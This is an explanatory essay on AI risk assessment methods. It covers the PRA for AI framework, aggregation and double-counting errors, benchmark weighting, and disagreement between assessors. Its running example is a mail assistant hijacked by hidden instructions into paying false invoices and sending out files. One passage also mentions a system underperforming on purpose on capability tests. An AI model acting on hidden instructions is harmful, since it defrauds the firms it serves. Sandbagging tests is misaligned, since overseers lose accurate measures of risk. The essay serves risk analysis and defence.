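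The regulator would also need to know which firms' assistants run on the same model, since a shared model could cause all of them to fail. Hammond and colleagues point to *ecosystem graphs*, which record how data, models and products depend on one another. They also suggest testing different companies' agents together, though developers may not want to share unreleased models with competitors. Governments could provide a neutral place for these tests. Simulations of whole populations of agents are also possible, but they have to be simple enough to run and realistic enough to make useful predictions.

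Some safeguards work without identifying a culprit. Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too sharply, as happened in the flash crash. A bank could pause payments between two accounts after five days of corrections in a row, which would have stopped the loop between the two agents at an error of $538. Deciding who pays for that error is harder. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether anyone is liable for what one agent does, and how to divide responsibility when several contribute.

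Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians, not only engineers, to help assess harm to a whole society, because many in those fields study how unintended bad outcomes arise. Acting on the results would require agreement on what the problem is and where the limits lie, a way to monitor compliance, and the power to punish violators. Within a country, they write, the main obstacle tends to be that regulators lack resources and expertise, while between countries no authority can impose the rules.

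## Probabilistic risk assessment for AI: adding up overlapping risks

Regulators and developers with limited staff have to decide which dangers to deal with first. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) helps by giving each scenario a probability and a severity, as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment present a version for general-purpose AI, called the PRA for AI framework.

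The framework starts from a taxonomy whose categories overlap on purpose. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that real risks are too interconnected for strict boundaries and that overlap helps assessors cover more of them. Overlapping categories are good for finding risks, but adding them up later can cause large errors.

### Ten groups and 61 aspects

An *aspect* is a property of an AI system or its surroundings that can play a part in causing harm. The framework has four categories of aspect:

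- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as plan ahead or use software tools.
- *Domain knowledge* is what the system knows that could enable harm, for example about biology or security holes.
- *Affordances* are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as access to a payment tool.
- *Impact domains* are where the harm ends up: individuals, society or the biosphere.

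The taxonomy has five levels, with these categories at the top, followed by ten aspect groups, 61 aspects, clusters of related hazards, and individual hazards. The entries on the lowest two levels are only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that suit the system they are assessing. The project's web page, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, shows only the top three levels.

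Assessors examine the aspects using three analyses. In a *bottleneck analysis*, they hold every aspect but one fixed and ask what would become possible if that one reached its highest plausible level. For the mail assistant, they might leave the language model as it is and imagine that the assistant had unlimited access to the firm's bank account. One false invoice could then empty the account, a danger that capability thresholds miss.

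A *competence-incompetence analysis* separates harm a system causes by succeeding at something people don't want from harm it causes by failing at something they do want. The hijack of the mail assistant involves both, because the assistant is good at finding and sending files but bad at distinguishing messages from orders. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and they warn that assessors often overlook combinations of the two.

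In an *aspect interaction analysis*, assessors ask whether two aspects together create a new path to harm or worsen an existing one. Reading strangers' mail loses no money by itself, and neither does a payment tool that only managers can trigger, but the combination could. The ten groups form 45 pairs, but the 61 aspects form 1,830. For combinations of three or more, the framework relies on lists of known and imagined threats instead of a full search.

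### From hidden text to a risk level

The framework is for harm on a large scale. Its lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so one firm's loss of $5,000 doesn't register. Suppose instead that a developer is assessing a mail assistant that 10,000 firms use. One of the paper's own examples is similar: an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in a system's knowledge base, and an AI agent later obeys them and forwards sensitive data. With invented numbers, the assessment of the mail assistant could go as follows:

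1. The assessor starts from the aspect "autonomous data management", because the assistant takes in documents from outside without a person checking them.
2. The hazard closest to this aspect is that an outsider hides instructions in a message.
3. The assistant treats the hidden text as an order. To describe how the risk spreads, the assessor can choose from 26 *propagation operators*. "Correlation" fits here, because all 10,000 assistants run on one model and would tend to make the same mistake.
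4. The assistants pay false invoices and send out files. This harm falls under two further aspects, "economic & opportunities" and "privacy & security".
5. If 4,000 firms pay $5,000 each, the damage is $20 million, which is severity level 1 out of 6.
6. The assessor puts the chance that a gang tries this within a year at 50%. If it does, the chance that the text gets past the filters is 20%, and the chance that the damage then reaches $10 million before anyone stops it is also 20%. Multiplying the three gives 2%, which falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.
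7. A table converts the severity and the likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The result here is 4.

A spreadsheet then produces a report card showing the highest risk level in each of the ten aspect groups. Because of the hijack, the level for "agency", the group that contains autonomous data management, is 4 unless another scenario there is rated higher.

The assessor will probably think of the hijack again when they reach the aspect "tool accessibility", and once more at "economic & opportunities". An assessor who missed it the first time therefore gets two more chances to notice it, as with HAZOP's repeated prompts. During the search, the only drawback of the overlap is the extra time it takes.

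### How 5% becomes 9%

Suppose the developer also keeps a register with three categories (security, fraud and privacy) and estimates the probability of a serious loss in each within a year. The estimates are based on four mutually exclusive scenarios, so at most one happens in any year.

| Scenario | Probability | Security | Fraud | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes assistants send out files and pay false invoices | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
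| Attackers shut the assistants down | 1% | 1% | – | – |
| Dishonest employees use the assistants to cheat customers | 1% | – | 1% | – |
| The assistants send files to the wrong people by mistake | 1% | – | – | 1% |
| Total | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Each category's 3% is correct. A manager who adds the three figures gets 9%, which is higher than the 5% probability of a serious loss because the sum counts the hijack three times.

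Mathematicians correct such sums with the *inclusion-exclusion* formula. For three categories *S*, *F* and *V*, it is

*P*(*S* or *F* or *V*) = *P*(*S*) + *P*(*F*) + *P*(*V*) − *P*(*S* and *F*) − *P*(*S* and *V*) − *P*(*F* and *V*) + *P*(*S* and *F* and *V*)

The first three terms add up to 9%. Each pair of categories shares the 2% for the hijack, so the next three terms subtract 6%. The first six terms have added the hijack's 2% three times and subtracted it three times, so the last term adds it back once, which gives 9% − 6% + 2% = 5%.

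The formula is unwieldy for long lists, since ten categories need 1,023 terms. It is simpler to give each distinct scenario one row and one probability, as the table does, and tag the row with its categories. The fraud team can still look up every scenario with its tag, and the total comes from the "Probability" column alone. A manager who knows the three category figures but not the overlap can still say that the total lies between 3%, if all three categories contain the same scenarios, and 9%, if they share none.

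Double counting also distorts decisions about safeguards, because it makes any safeguard against a scenario with many tags look more effective than it is. If the developer found a way to prevent the hijack completely, the sum of the categories would fall by two thirds, from 9% to 3%, while the real probability would fall by only two fifths, from 5% to 3%.

Financial losses are different because one event can cause several separate ones. Suppose the hijack costs $12 million in false payments, $6 million in dealing with the leaked files and $2 million in repairs. If the fraud, privacy and security teams each record only their own part and multiply it by 2%, their expected losses add up to $400,000, which is correct. If each team records the full $20 million, the total triples to $1.2 million. A register can therefore divide the cost of a scenario among categories, as long as each team knows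 which part to record.

The total also depends on whether the scenarios are mutually exclusive. If they were independent instead, two could happen in the same year, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.99³, or about 4.9%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) uses this kind of formula to combine different routes to a successful cyberattack. Applying it to the three category totals would give 8.7%, which is nearly as wrong as the simple sum, because the categories aren't independent. The paper avoids that mistake by directly calculating any step that several routes share before combining the routes.

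### What the report card does with duplicates

The PRA for AI framework avoids this error in its headline figures because they are maximums, not sums. The report card shows the highest level in each aspect group, and the overall figure is the highest level on the card. If the assessor logs the hijack under three groups, the overall level is still 4.

Other parts of the output are more prone to double counting. The report card would show a 4 in three groups, which a reader could mistake for three separate dangers. A second output, the *tallied risk matrix*, counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, so it would count the hijack three times. The paper has no rule for merging duplicates, although the scenario log includes the reasoning a reviewer would need to spot them.

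The framework includes a form of tagging called *focused aggregation*, in which assessors link each scenario to broader dimensions of harm, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the breakdown of governance. This is harmless as long as nobody adds up the dimensions. Wisakanto and colleagues also argue against reducing an assessment to one number for the whole system, which they say hides how different risks show up in society.

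Taking the maximum also has a drawback, since it ignores how many dangers there are. Suppose an assessor finds 40 distinct scenarios, each of which would cause $7 billion in damage and has a probability of 1 in 20,000. Each gets risk level 3, so the report card shows a 3. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 500, and a single scenario with that probability and severity would get a 5. An assessor who describes the same dangers as one broad scenario therefore reports a higher level than a more thorough colleague who lists all 40. Splitting dangers into more entries can lower the reported level, whereas it can raise a sum.

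The maximum also rises with the size of the team. When assessors disagree, they first compare their reasoning and then keep the highest remaining estimate, to avoid underestimating a risk. A team of ten is more likely than a team of two to include someone with a very high estimate, so comparing two AI systems is fair only if similar teams assessed both.

### Splitting a category in a benchmark

The way people divide risks into categories affects an average as well as a sum, even though an average never exceeds the highest score in it. Suppose a benchmark scores two models on security, fraud and privacy, where a higher score means a safer model, and the overall score is the simple average of the three.

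| | Security | Fraud | Privacy | Average of three | Average after splitting security in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Model B | 75 | 80 | 80 | 78.3 | 77.5 |

Model B has the higher average at first. The benchmark's designers then divide security into attacks through messages and attacks through web pages, and each model gets its old security score on both. Security now makes up half of the average instead of a third, so Model A has the higher average, although neither model's behavior has changed. The experiments on partition dependence found a similar effect in people's judgement, but here the averaging alone causes it.

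There are many ways to divide risks in a long taxonomy, and the choice can affect how much each subject counts in a benchmark score. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues published AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risk categories from government regulations and company policies, and AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on it. If all 314 categories counted equally, a subject with 30 of them would have about 10% of the weight. Splitting each of those 30 in two would raise its share to 17%. A legislator who writes a detailed rule about one danger and a vague one about another could therefore affect how a benchmark ranks models.

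Averaging over test questions instead of categories doesn't solve the problem, because each category's weight then depends on how many questions it has. The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues is a newer tool that also takes its categories from a policy text. For this dashboard, AI judges graded about twelve times as many answers on manipulation as on loss of control. An equal average of its four risks would give the two the same weight.

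A benchmark's designers can keep the ranking from changing when a category is split by fixing the weight of each broad category. If security keeps a third of the total and its two parts share that third, both models keep their old averages. Somebody still has to decide that security deserves a third, and the designers should publish that decision with the scores. They could also show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights, or leave out the overall average.

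### One risk along seven dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. The right-hand column applies these dimensions to the hijack.

| Dimension | Possible values | The hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Both |
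| Entity | Humans, AI, a combination | A combination |
| Polarity | One agent, several agents | One, unless a supplier's agent confirms the invoice |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Direct |
| Reach | Only those directly involved, or others too | Others too, because the files contain customers' data |
| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of one | First |

The hijack has seven descriptions in Chin's scheme but remains one risk, so the scheme puts the tagging remedy into practice. The scheme also has a value for risks caused by a combination of humans and AI, which is information that other lists lose. The MIT repository's causal taxonomy, for example, puts joint causes under "other", together with unclear ones.

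Most of the values come with suggested measures, such as customer identity checks for intentional harm, a map of the agents' interactions for risks involving several agents, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for non-linear risks. A developer can therefore use the profile to choose safeguards before anyone estimates probabilities.

Chin applies the scheme to six catastrophic risks, including cyber offence and both sudden and gradual loss of control, and traces each from a hazard through an event to its consequences. Some of the values are open to dispute. Chin gives attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons the value "internalized" for reach, meaning that the harm stays mainly with those directly involved, but most victims of a biological weapon would have had no part in the attack. A developer who relied on that value would skip the measures for harm to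 third parties.

Chin's paths have no probabilities, so they avoid the errors that come from adding up overlapping risks, but they also can't show whether preventing cyber offence deserves more money than preventing loss of control. A developer could use Chin's dimensions as tags in a risk register and estimate each scenario's probability separately.

### How precise are the numbers?

Probabilities for events that have never happened are easy to invent and hard to check. To address this, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and require assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions. They don't expect the results to be perfectly reproducible.

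If each of the three estimates behind the hijack's 2% probability could be half or double its stated value, the probability could be anywhere from 0.25% to 16%. Across that 64-fold range, the bands give a risk level of either 3 or 4. The level is stable partly because it conveys so little information. At the lowest severity, a scenario with a 1% chance and one that is certain both get a 4. If the developer's new filter cut the probability from 90% to 2%, the report card wouldn't change.

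Some of the framework's thresholds also look mistaken. At severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage threshold is the death threshold multiplied by $10 million. At level 4 the multiplier is $1 million, which suggests a missing zero. A disaster that cost $100 billion therefore counts as "devastating" instead of "severe". The likelihood scale also has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. These slips are easy to correct, but they matter because the framework is meant to make assessments comparable.

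Adding detail to an estimate can make it seem more accurate than it is, because the result then depends on many assumptions with little evidence behind them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that complex models are worthwhile when there is so little data.

Jackson and colleagues say that the common assumption that the parts of a risk model are independent is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Treating such abilities as independent makes the estimate of total risk too low, as happened with reactor safeguards that shared a cause of failure. Double counting makes the estimate too high, but the two errors won't reliably cancel out.

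Murray and colleagues point to a possible common cause of error in all their estimates. Their models use the results of capability tests. If the tests understate what an AI system can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system underperformed on purpose, the models will underestimate every risk.

### Weak data and missing scenarios

Researchers can check flood models against records of floods, but they can't check AI risk models this way because the catastrophes in them haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can validate a model without outcomes to compare it with, and the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes. Near-misses would help, but few people document them well. Test results are an imperfect substitute because they show that an AI system has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance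 on how to use test results in a wider model of risk.

Developers therefore depend on expert judgement, which is hard to obtain. For a single risk model, Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills. They also tried using language models as experts. When they swapped one cybersecurity benchmark for another, the models' answers changed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This consistency doesn't show that the answers were accurate, and the models agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts.

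Unlisted scenarios are a further problem. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues set their model's "leak" term to zero. Such models normally include this term to cover causes the analysts didn't think of. They don't claim to have found every route or give a figure for total risk, because each scenario needed so much detail that they had to give up breadth. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods in effect produce a lower bound. A lower bound can help a developer decide which danger to work on first, but it can't show that total risk is below a safety limit.

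Numerical estimates can still be useful. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of ten times more damage is much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". They want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can produce different damage estimates but still show the same safeguard working best. Similarly, the reactor study's ranking of accidents held up better than its total.

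### Disagreement between assessors

Two teams assessing the same AI system may give it different risk levels. Wisakanto and colleagues compare types of risk assessment on nine criteria and rate probabilistic risk assessment "high" on seven, but "low" on enforcing objectivity. They haven't published figures on how often their assessors agree.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how closely assessors agreed when using a different method. Two assessors each gave 30 scores from 0 to 3 for the strength of security controls. They agreed exactly on 60% of the scores and were within one level of each other on 96.7%, or all but one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how the calculation weights larger disagreements.

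That is fairly good agreement, but two assessors are a small sample, and they were judging safeguards that already existed. Predicting how a new danger will spread through society is harder. A difference of one level also matters more on the likelihood scale in PRA for AI, where it usually means a factor of ten.

### Has anyone tried it?

Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework during its development. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, the reviewers liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper. Neither opinion shows that the estimates are accurate or that two teams would reach the same ones.

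There appears to be no published trial. The PRA for AI workbook page describes an alpha version from November 2024 and lists a detailed case study of a foundation model as an upcoming addition.

A useful trial could be run before any catastrophe happens. Several teams could separately assess the same mail assistant, and the organisers could compare the teams' risk levels, the scenarios behind them and how often each team logged the hijack. If half the teams used a version of the taxonomy with one aspect group split in two, the trial would also show how much the report card depends on the categories.
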